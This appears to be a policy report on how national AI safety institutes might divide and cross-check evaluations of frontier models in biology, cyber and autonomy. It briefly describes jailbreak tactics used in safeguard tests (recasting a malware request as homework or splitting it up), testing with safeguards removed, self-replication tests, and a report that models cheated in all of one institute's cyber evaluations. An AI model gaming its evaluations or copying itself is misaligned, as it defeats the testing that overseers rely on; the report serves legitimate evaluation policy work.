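# Dividing AI safety evaluations among national institutes and checking each other's results

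## What are the national AI safety institutes, and what do they test?

A national AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for dangerous abilities. It checks whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether the model could act on its own in ways its operators can't stop. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and nine countries and the EU now belong to an international network of them. Because the institutes all face much the same models, from a handful of companies, they could in principle split the work. One could lead on biology, another on cybersecurity and a third on autonomy (what a model can do with nobody directing it), with each relying on the others' findings. They don't appear to have fully divided the work this way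 yet.

### Six institutes compared

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the early British, American and Japanese institutes as technical organisations inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. If such an institute finds that a model gives effective help with a pathogen, it can tell ministers and the developer, but it can't order the developer to withhold the model. Official names vary (safety institute, security institute, center, office), but this report calls them all "institutes".

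The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. In July 2026 the prime minister moved it from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Besides hacking, its listed research areas include how well a model's protections against misuse hold up, whether AI systems behave as intended, whether a model could copy itself or do its own AI research, and how much models can sway people's views.

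The American body has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name is in line with an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with cyber, biological and chemical risks named first. It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors and is tasked with helping to ensure American dominance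 of international standards. Partner institutes would have to keep that last task in mind when weighing American results.

According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy, reports in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that the administration halted the centre's model assessment reports in June 2026. However, the centre may not have stopped publishing entirely, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and has published incident-response guidance under the centre's newest name. The halt may have come late in June, or it may not cover foreign models and general guidance.

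Unlike the national institutes, the EU AI Office regulates the AI market across the EU. It also has a safety unit that does much of what an institute does, so its evaluators work beside officials who can compel developers to act. The unit's findings could in principle become evidence in an enforcement case, so the office has reason to want tests it can defend in detail. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 to do evaluations and light-touch standards work. Singapore gave the role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre. When Araujo and colleagues wrote, Canada had announced an institute but published little about it, and they could not tell whether the Singaporean and Canadian bodies matched the British model.

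| Institute | Money and staff | Power over developers | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m a year; more than 100 technical staff | None | AI Security Institute, Transformer |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10m a year, about $15m in 2026 with a loan; less than a third of the UK's staff | None | Associated Press, Transformer |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m to set up | Regulator | Araujo and colleagues |
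| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unclear in 2024 | None | Araujo and colleagues |
| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | $37m to set up, in 2022 | Unclear in 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |
| Canada AI Safety Institute | C$50m, as of 2024 | Unclear in 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |

Only the top two rows can be compared closely, because the lower four are at least two years old and a set-up grant is not a yearly budget. Published estimates of the gap between those two differ. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer puts British funding at almost six times the American level. Most of the difference arises because the Associated Press counts only the yearly $10m of American funding, whereas Transformer adds half of a $10m loan spread over two years. The gap is likely to widen, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious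 plan for AI* (2026) includes a further £120m for the British institute. The United States therefore has most of the leading developers but a small testing body, and the best-funded institute is in Britain, which has few such developers.

### Four kinds of test

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether anything can prevent a given behavior. Most of the institutes' evaluations fall into four kinds, which differ greatly in cost and in what they can show.

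The cheapest test is the automated question set. A program asks the model a fixed list of questions, such as three hundred multiple-choice questions about why a virology experiment failed, and marks the answers against a key. Anyone who has the questions and the model can rerun the test in an afternoon. It measures what the model knows, not what a person could do with the model's help.

In an agentic evaluation, the model is given a goal and a set of tools, and takes many steps to reach the goal. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, gave the Associated Press the example of booking a flight. An evaluator who checks only whether the booking exists will pass a run in which the agent made a serious mistake, such as paying with the wrong person's card, so someone has to review the whole record of steps. The same problem arises with the harder goals an institute would set, such as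 breaking into a practice network.

Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections can be bypassed. For example, a tester asks for malware, is refused, and tries again by presenting the request as homework or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. The safeguards have to be on for these tests, but they often need to be off for tests of raw ability, because a refusal hides what the model can do. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. Two institutes that report testing the same model may therefore be testing versions with different safeguards.

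An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task. Two groups of volunteers get the same task, such as growing a harmless virus in a laboratory. One group may use the model and the internet, the other only the internet, and the difference in how well they do is the model's uplift. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring what a government wants to know, which is whether the model makes a dangerous project easier for a real person.

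Test results depend heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and settings to draw out a model's best performance before measuring it. A tester who does this badly will underestimate the model's abilities. When an institute finds no dangerous ability, readers cannot tell from that result alone whether the model lacks the ability or the test missed it.

### Access by permission

The institutes can test a model before its release only if the developer gives them access. In the United States, developers do this under voluntary agreements. The centre announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and by then, according to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. As Transformer points out, neither the federal government nor the companies have a legal duty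 to act on the centre's findings. The British institute also has pre-deployment access to leading models but no regulatory powers to enforce it, and that access came into dispute in 2026.

Transformer also reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American one. This is some evidence that the British institute is good at finding vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence that the American one failed to find them, since findings from a classified test would be unlikely to appear in a company's public document.

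Developers give institutes access to their models voluntarily, which limits how governments can divide the testing, whatever they agree among themselves. An institute can lead the testing of a model only if the developer grants it access, and that permission may not extend to sharing the results with a foreign government.

### The Network and its change of name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, which governments issued at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Representatives of ten bodies launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, help governments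 and society understand the risks, and suggest ways to reduce harm. They chose four areas to begin with: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses the word "safety" only in the group's old name. The stated purpose is now to build shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do, and the stated benefits are public trust and wider adoption.

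NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents US participation in the network as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises the San Diego talks, lists as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing measured could lead to real damage.

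The change altered only the Network's purpose, not its members' own mandates, and both the British and American institutes still work on cyber risk. A purpose limited to measurement may also be easier for ten governments with different politics to share, and dividing evaluations among institutes would first require sound measurement. But the members gave up a common statement of why they test. On paper, a member can now participate fully in the Network without agreeing that dangerous abilities are the most important thing to measure.

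### Five steps that "cooperation" covers

On testing, the founding members wrote that their work "may include" joint exercises and the sharing of results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". Wording that loose fits almost any level of commitment, and so does the word "cooperation". It can mean any of five things, each asking more of the institutes than the one before:

1. Sharing a method. An institute gives others its questions, software or written procedure. The British institute does this with Inspect, its testing software, which anyone may use.
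2. Running a test together. Two or more institutes test a model to a common plan, as the British and American institutes and others in the Network have done.
3. Sharing a result. An institute tells others what it found, in full or in summary. They are free to disbelieve it.
4. Accepting a result. The receiving institute treats the finding as good enough to stand in for a test of its own, and does not run one.
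5. Acting on a result. A government or a developer does something because of the finding, such as delaying a release or adding a safeguard.

Dividing evaluations by specialty saves work only if institutes accept each other's findings and spend their time on something else. Suppose the British institute tests a new model on biology, finds nothing alarming and sends its report to Ottawa. If the Canadian institute then runs its own biology test, it might learn something from comparing the results, but it saves no work. The founding members did not promise to accept each other's findings. The closest they came was a plan for shared approaches to interpreting tests, "where appropriate". After San Diego, the AI Security Institute still listed even what information evaluators should share as an open question.

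The institute that accepts a finding is seldom the body that decides what to do about it, even within one country. When the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the American centre seems to have tested the model in question only days earlier. According to Transformer, the centre's evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers and business leaders.

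## Why would institutes divide the work, and along what lines?

The main reason to divide the work is a shortage of qualified staff. Testing whether a model helps someone handle a dangerous virus requires people who understand both virology and language models, and few do. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that institutes compete for such staff with generously funded AI companies, and not every country can afford to. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the more established institutes at about 20 to 30 staff each in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Spread evenly over biology, cyber and autonomy, that is seven to ten people per subject, even if none of them worked in management or administration.

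Tests also take far more work to build than to repeat. Someone has to write the questions, construct the practice network that the model will try to break into, and work out how to score a run. If six institutes each build their own test, they do this work six times. They can avoid that without dividing the evaluations, by sharing a test and each running it themselves. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that it was opening up more of the research software behind its evaluations, beyond Inspect. The work of building tests justifies a division mainly where an institute can't hand its test over, for example because the questions would themselves help someone make a weapon.

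Institutes have little time to test a model before its release, and the developer controls how much. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French institute has advised evaluators who lack time, computing power, access or expertise to start with light tests and go deeper only where those pick up a signal. That is sensible for an institute working alone, but a light test can easily miss an ability that takes effort to draw out. An institute with only one domain to cover could spend all the available time on it.

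Developers also have reason to want fewer testers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that companies would not want to supply the same information repeatedly or wait through many rounds of tests that yield the same evidence. CSIS, in a paper that Microsoft supported financially, says it is often prohibitively costly for a company to prove a product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions.

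However, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) warn in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will share the results. A company might well prefer six confidential tests to one whose result goes to six governments, especially if one of those governments can penalize it.

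### Who has proposed specialisation

Most of the published proposals date from 2024, when governments were setting up the Network, and all are tentative. The OECD post said that countries "might consider adopting a division of labour based on geographical or thematic specialisations". Belfield wrote of "some degree of specialisation", with one institute concentrating on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and another on how much models raise people's skills in biology. He thought this could be more efficient than each institute doing a little of everything. *Safer together*, a later post on the OECD site about a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, suggested that some institutes might take incident response and others technical evaluations. It said this would ease the competition for staff, provided the institutes shared what they learned.

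CSIS thought it "premature to assign specific responsibilities", because most of the institutes were only months old. It recommended that members later draw on their comparative advantages. The American, British and Singaporean institutes would do more of the work for now, and members such as Kenya and Australia would contribute in more specialised ways. IAPS proposed working groups, each made up of the members with the most expertise in its subject. It feared that ten countries with different priorities would otherwise settle for the minimum they could all accept.

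None of these proposals assigns a risk domain to a named institute or specifies how much testing the other institutes would give up. These decisions are hard, and any saving depends on them. CSIS's reason for waiting has weakened now that the institutes are two years older. Even so, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still recommends starting with joint evaluations and exchanges of method, and only gradually exploring mutual recognition, under which each country would accept results produced in the others.

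Some specialisation has come about without a plan. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that governments often specialise in risks that fit their national priorities and security expertise. Private evaluators also specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models, and SecureBio on biological risk. If each government chooses for itself, several may pick cyber risk, while other risks may go uncovered because each government assumes another is handling them.

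### Four lines of division

Most people have in mind a split by risk domain. This suits the shortage of experts and facilities because each domain needs its own, and a virologist can't easily take over a hacking test. The Network used a small version of this split in a 2025 exercise on AI agents, where Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information while Britain led on cybersecurity (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). The difficulty is that an institute leading on biology would need access from every major developer, because a finding about one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

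Institutes could instead divide a single evaluation by stage, with one designing the tasks, another running the model, and others translating, scoring and analysing. Only the institute that runs the model needs access to it, so institutes that developers refuse access can still take part. But some stages carry more influence than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "framework authority", the power to decide what counts as harm and how to score it, from "content authority", the freedom to contribute tasks or languages within someone else's rules. An institute with only content authority can add a phishing task in Kiswahili, but another institute decides what counts as a successful attack. Working by stages is also slow, because the scorers have to wait for the runs and the analysts for the scores, so it suits a research exercise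 better than a rushed test before release.

Division by language is probably the easiest to agree on, since few institutes other than Korea's want to test models in Korean. The testing needs native speakers, because automated scoring works unevenly across languages. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues report that in the 2025 agent exercise it was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Dividing the work this way matters most for testing safeguards, because a request that a model refuses in English may succeed in another language. It widens coverage but saves little work, since hardly anyone was duplicating the Kiswahili tests.

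Finally, institutes could divide the work by developer, with one testing everything from OpenAI and another everything from Google. The OECD post's "geographical" specialisation might amount to this, if each institute tested the companies on its own territory, though the small American centre would then have to test most of the leading models. Each developer would deal with one set of officials and need only one secure connection. But every institute would still need experts in every domain, so the shortage of specialists would remain. Comparing two companies' models would also become harder, because different teams would have tested them.

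Of these, only the split by risk domain directly addresses the shortage of specialists. A workable plan would probably start with that split and add language work within each domain.

### Who would assign the work

At present nobody has the power to divide the work among the institutes. Britain coordinates the Network, but the UK government described its role as "helping shape" efforts at rigorous measurement, and its announcement mentions no power to assign tasks to other institutes or take them away. The results so far fit that limited role. By July 2026, according to UK AISI, the members had finished a first guidance document for outside evaluators, and the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes had each written an essay on one open question. This divides the work by topic, but only very lightly. Canada's essay covers what evaluators should disclose, for example, but Japan's institute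 can still work on the same question.

The IAPS paper proposes a fuller design with three tiers of membership. Core members, the countries with established institutes, would vote, lead the working groups and see everything the Network shares. In return, they would need strong cybersecurity and would take on duties such as hosting meetings. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, could join the groups and watch decisions without voting. Observers, including companies and universities, would give expert advice on particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent members, probably British and American, and one to three rotating ones. The secretariat isn't meant to become a centre of power, so the core members would presumably choose the lead institute. CSIS would give members a say in that choice in proportion to the money, time and expertise they contribute.

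The permanent American seat made more sense in 2024 than it does now, because the American centre is so unsettled. A larger problem is that core members can't get access to a model just by voting for it. The IAPS paper advised against seeking access to unreleased models for the Network as a whole, because the information was too sensitive to circulate among all the members and companies would probably prefer separate deals with individual institutes. It also suggested that companies may cooperate with the American and British governments partly because those governments can put pressure on firms in their territory, which the Network cannot. The core members could therefore name a biology lead that has no unreleased model to test.

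For now, agreements between pairs of institutes look more practical. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on evaluation practice and share research findings. Such a pair could decide who leads on what without waiting for eight other members.

### A staffing example

The savings from dividing the work would depend on how many specialists each government keeps for itself. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

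Suppose six institutes each employ ten specialists in biology, ten in cyber and ten in autonomy, or 180 in all. Now suppose instead that each domain has a lead institute, which designs and runs the main tests for everyone, and a checking institute, which tests whether the lead's result holds. The lead keeps ten specialists in the domain, the checker keeps four, and the other four institutes keep two each, enough to read the lead's report properly and ask probing questions. That makes 10 + 4 + (4 × 2) = 22 specialists per domain, or 66 in all, which is 114 fewer.

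Governments may want to keep more than two experts each, and the table shows what happens as that number rises. Once the other institutes keep more than four each, the checking team is assumed to grow to match, because it would be odd for the checker to have fewer experts than institutes with no role in the test.

| Specialists kept per domain by each of the other four institutes | Total specialists | Saving against 180 |
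|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 114 (63%) |
| 4 | 90 | 90 (50%) |
| 6 | 120 | 60 (33%) |
| 8 | 150 | 30 (17%) |
| 10 | 180 | None |

The totals leave out the staff needed to coordinate the work. If each institute needed three extra people to handle secure data and answer the others' questions, that would add 18 people, and the saving in the fourth row would fall from 30 to 12. A government that keeps eight biologists will also be tempted to have them run their own tests and to treat the lead institute's results only as a second opinion.

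How the same 66 people are spread also depends on who does the checking. If each institute takes one role, the three leads have 14 specialists each and the three checkers have eight. If the leads also check one another, they have 16 each and the other three institutes have six. The second arrangement is easier to run because the leads already have the access and equipment, but half the members would do no testing and only read the others' reports.

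The starting figure of 180 also overstates how many staff a split would free. Thirty specialists would have been the entire staff of an established institute in 2024. Without a split, a small institute would realistically have a thin team that covers some domains badly, so splitting the work would improve its coverage but free few staff. The much larger British institute could keep thirty specialists of its own, which makes it the most obvious lead but also the member that needs the arrangement least.

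### Objections to a split

If everyone relies on one lead institute, everyone suffers when it fails. *Safer together*, which favours specialisation, warns that relying too much on partners in critical areas could do great harm, because a political shift could end the cooperation. There is already concern about the United States. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) claims that it has withdrawn from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating role is "increasingly nominal". The evidence for this looks thin. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues record only that the United States took no part in the third of three exercises, and it was still listed as a member in July 2026. But if the American centre had been the sole lead on cyber that year, that one absence would have left a gap.

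If the lead institute stopped its work, the checking institute would be the natural one to take over, since its staff already know the tests. A checking team of four could probably rerun the old tests on a new model, but it would struggle to write harder ones once models became too capable for the old ones. It also might not get the access that the developer granted to the lead alone. A larger checking team would be a better backup, but it would reduce the savings from dividing the work.

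If other institutes rely on the lead's result, they may all miss what the lead misses. Having six institutes test separately reduces that risk, but less so when they use the same software and copy each other's prompts, because they then tend to miss the same things. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that any one institute has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If misses were independent, two institutes would both miss it 9% of the time, and six would all miss it less than 0.1% of the time. If 10 of those 30 percentage points instead come from a cause that all the institutes share, two would both miss it about 14% of the time, and six would all miss it about 10% of the time. It would be better to have one checker that works differently from the lead than four extra institutes that work the same way.

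That reply depends on the checker using different methods from the lead. The Network is working to agree on best practice, which makes results easier to compare but also makes methods more alike. A checker also needs to know what the lead did to try something else, yet the IAPS paper lists techniques for eliciting a model's abilities among the things an institute might prefer to withhold. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, likewise argues that the British and American institutes should keep some categories of information from the Network. If the lead keeps its best techniques to itself, the checker may find nothing because its own are weaker.

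Smaller institutes object instead that they would end up doing the clerical work, and the record so far gives them some grounds. In the three joint exercises that Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues studied, the lead institutes ran the models, while the reports mention no model runs by Kenya or Canada. Canada is a rich country, so money alone doesn't explain this, and either institute may have chosen its role. Kenya's role also grew, from annotating answers in one exercise to building new tasks on fraud and phishing in the next. Still, the lead ran those tasks on its own platform, with scoring rules from elsewhere.

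The same paper sets out conditions that would change this. Each participant would lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and would get computing power and model access directly, on written terms lasting several years. Participants could also publish separately and keep using the tools they helped to build. These conditions are good but hard to meet. An institute that leads a category needs a full team for it, and direct access to unreleased models is what developers are least likely to give to ten institutes. CSIS's idea of giving members influence in proportion to what they contribute would make matters worse, since an institute that starts with little to offer would have little say over whether its role grows. Associate members in the IAPS tiers face the same risk, because they would work without a vote. A more modest version might give small institutes real control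 of a narrow subject, such as fraud in their own region, and leave the biology and cyber leads where they are.

Finally, some dangers span more than one domain. For example, an AI agent might break into a DNA manufacturer's ordering system to get round the checks on dangerous sequences. The cyber lead and the biology lead might each find the model's skills in their own domain middling, and neither would test the combination. In an institute that covers both subjects, the two teams can at least talk informally. The time-limited working groups in the IAPS proposal could build joint tests for such cases, with members from both leads. But someone has to think of the combination first, and specialists in one domain aren't the most likely people to do so. The coordinator could keep a few generalists to look for such combinations, which would cost little compared with the savings in the table's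 first two rows. They would need to see both leads' unpublished findings, which are among the results that governments are most reluctant to share.

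## What would specialists in biology, cyber and autonomy each need?

The institute leading on biology would need a laboratory and months of time. The cyber lead would need simulated networks for models to attack and a close relationship with its country's cyber agency. The autonomy lead would mostly need tasks so long and hard that the newest models still fail them. All three would need models with some safeguards switched off.

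Governments also have classified information about threats, which private testers lack. When Microsoft agreed to let the American and British institutes test its models, it argued that such testing needs national security expertise that only these institutes and their partner agencies have, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft had reason to flatter its new partners, and private evaluators do a good deal of the unclassified work. But a private tester can't easily find out which pathogens or hacking methods worry an intelligence service.

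### Biology

The simplest biology tests measure what a model knows. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions cover topics such as designing experiments and interpreting the output of scientific software. People with PhDs scored 38% on the biology set. Models overtook them in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than the experts, which works out to a score of roughly 61%.

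An institute needs scientists with doctorates to write biology questions, and more such scientists to answer them and set the human baseline. It also has to keep the questions secret, because a model that has seen them in training will score too well and because some questions would be useful to an attacker. It doesn't need a laboratory for this work. SecureBio, for example, ran its own virology and molecular biology questions on an unreleased model, which outscored every expert in the comparison.

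However, beginners may not know what to ask such a model or when its answers are wrong, and laboratory work takes manual skill that written questions can't test. To find out whether a model helps beginners, an institute has to run an uplift study in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless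 virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

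These results don't rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that the main result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that the models helped modestly, but they may not have helped at all.

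It's also unclear how closely the trial resembles an attack. A determined attacker might use the models better than these participants, who had four hours of training in using them. About 40% of the group with the models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts of an attack.

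AISI's own laboratory work looks more alarming. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. The two findings can both be true, because writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out. But a government that received only the first finding would form a very different view of the danger from one that received only the second.

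Such a trial is expensive. The participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in all. At an illustrative $20 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $450,000. The organisers also needed a laboratory, materials, scientific staff, an independent statistician and an ethics review. They needed the developers' cooperation because the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The American centre, with $10m a year, could afford very few such trials.

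The results also go out of date quickly. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session on 22 August 2025. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, and by the end of that month Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. An institute could publish faster, but developers are unlikely to delay a release for the eight weeks of laboratory work. A trial like this would therefore usually inform decisions about the next model.

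A positive finding would stay useful longer than a negative one. If an institute shows that one model helps novices a lot, that model's successors will probably help at least as much, so partners can act on the result without waiting for a new trial. A finding that a model gives little help may no longer hold for the next model.

Britain has the strongest public record in biology, with question sets, computer-based design tasks and laboratory studies. The American centre can draw on the TRAINS Taskforce, which ExecutiveGov describes as a group of AI and national security experts from across the government. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the centre, supported by the taskforce and the Network, lead the testing of biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems for designing things like proteins. Unlike the 2024 proposals,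 this one names an institute and a subject. But it is a recommendation for American policy, and it doesn't require other countries to stop their own tests.

Biology is where a partner would gain most from a lead institute, since few governments can afford their own laboratory trials. The partner would also have to take most on trust there, because the lead can easily share a conclusion abroad but most needs to protect the questions, laboratory plans and conversations behind it.

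### Cyber

The British institute tests models' hacking ability in two ways. It has 96 narrow tasks in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), they range from problems for people with a technical background but little security experience to problems that usually require someone with ten years in the field. But an attack on a company takes many such steps in sequence. To test whether a model can carry out such a sequence, the institute builds ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses.

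One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete run, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives the May results. The July results come from a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by Britain's AISI and the American centre, then called CAISI (CAISI, 2026).

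| Results published | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The two most reliable publicly released closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development. Ten runs are too few to rank models with similar scores, but scores have clearly risen overall. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, and by July the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3, whose developer planned to let anyone download it, averaged 17 but finished the range once. The range went from unsolved to solvable by such a model in about three months, and it no longer separates the strongest models well.

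Negative results became outdated just as fast. In April, Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned at the time that the failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network. In May, the newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts. A partner that had taken the April failure as reassurance would have had to reconsider within weeks.

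The ranges are also easier targets than many company networks because they have no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. The institute is now building ranges with active defences.

Building a cyber range takes skilled security engineers, but running one is cheap. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85 at the developers' advertised prices, or about $850 for ten runs. That is far less than a laboratory trial in biology costs, so an institute can afford to test every new version of a model. The institute also needs isolated computers and staff to read what the models did, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

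Using a public test would save the institutes even the work of building one, but models soon become too capable for it to be useful. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, asks models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In July, CAISI found that the strongest models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material already, and built a new set from 20 more recent flaws.

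During that second test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. An institute in the same position would have to tell the software's maker, and it couldn't safely send its partners the full record until there was a fix, because attackers would pay for that information. Cyber results are otherwise the easiest of the three to share, since a range is software that another institute can copy and use to test the same model.

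Cyber testing also depends on close ties to national cyber agencies, which know how attacks happen and can warn the companies at risk. Britain's AI Security Institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses, and with the Government Cyber Coordination Centre on using models to find weaknesses in government systems. Stanciuc reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing whether leading American models can carry out cyberattacks.

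Britain and the United States have both published results in cyber, and both have agencies that want results quickly. Either could lead the cyber evaluations while the other checks the results. But neither government is likely to give up its own testing, so most of the savings would go to the other members.

### Autonomy

Autonomy is the hardest of the three domains to define. AISI's early *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* described autonomy as including a system's ability to copy itself online and to persuade or deceive people. More recently, the AI Security Institute has sorted its autonomy tasks into three groups: basic skills a model would need before it could do something more dangerous, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication, in which the model tries to spread to other computers.

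According to AISI, models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on software tasks that take a person more than an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. The self-replication tests are simplified, though, and as of December 2025 the institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted.

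Many testers summarise such results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. To find the horizon, they run the model on tasks of many lengths and estimate the length at which its success rate falls to the chosen level. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

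AISI can only calculate a model's time horizon if the model fails some of the tasks. The longest task in its narrow cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. Both models were working under a tight token limit. AISI keeps that limit partly because models succeed too often without it for the institute to calculate a horizon.

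Harder tasks take a long time to prepare because experts have to do them first. If an institute timed three experts on each of twenty 40-hour tasks, the work would take 2,400 hours, or more than a year for one person. AISI calculates from METR's data that horizons on software tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months. If that continued, the new tasks could be too easy soon after they were ready. Institutes could share this work without choosing a lead, since each could write a few long tasks and pass them on.

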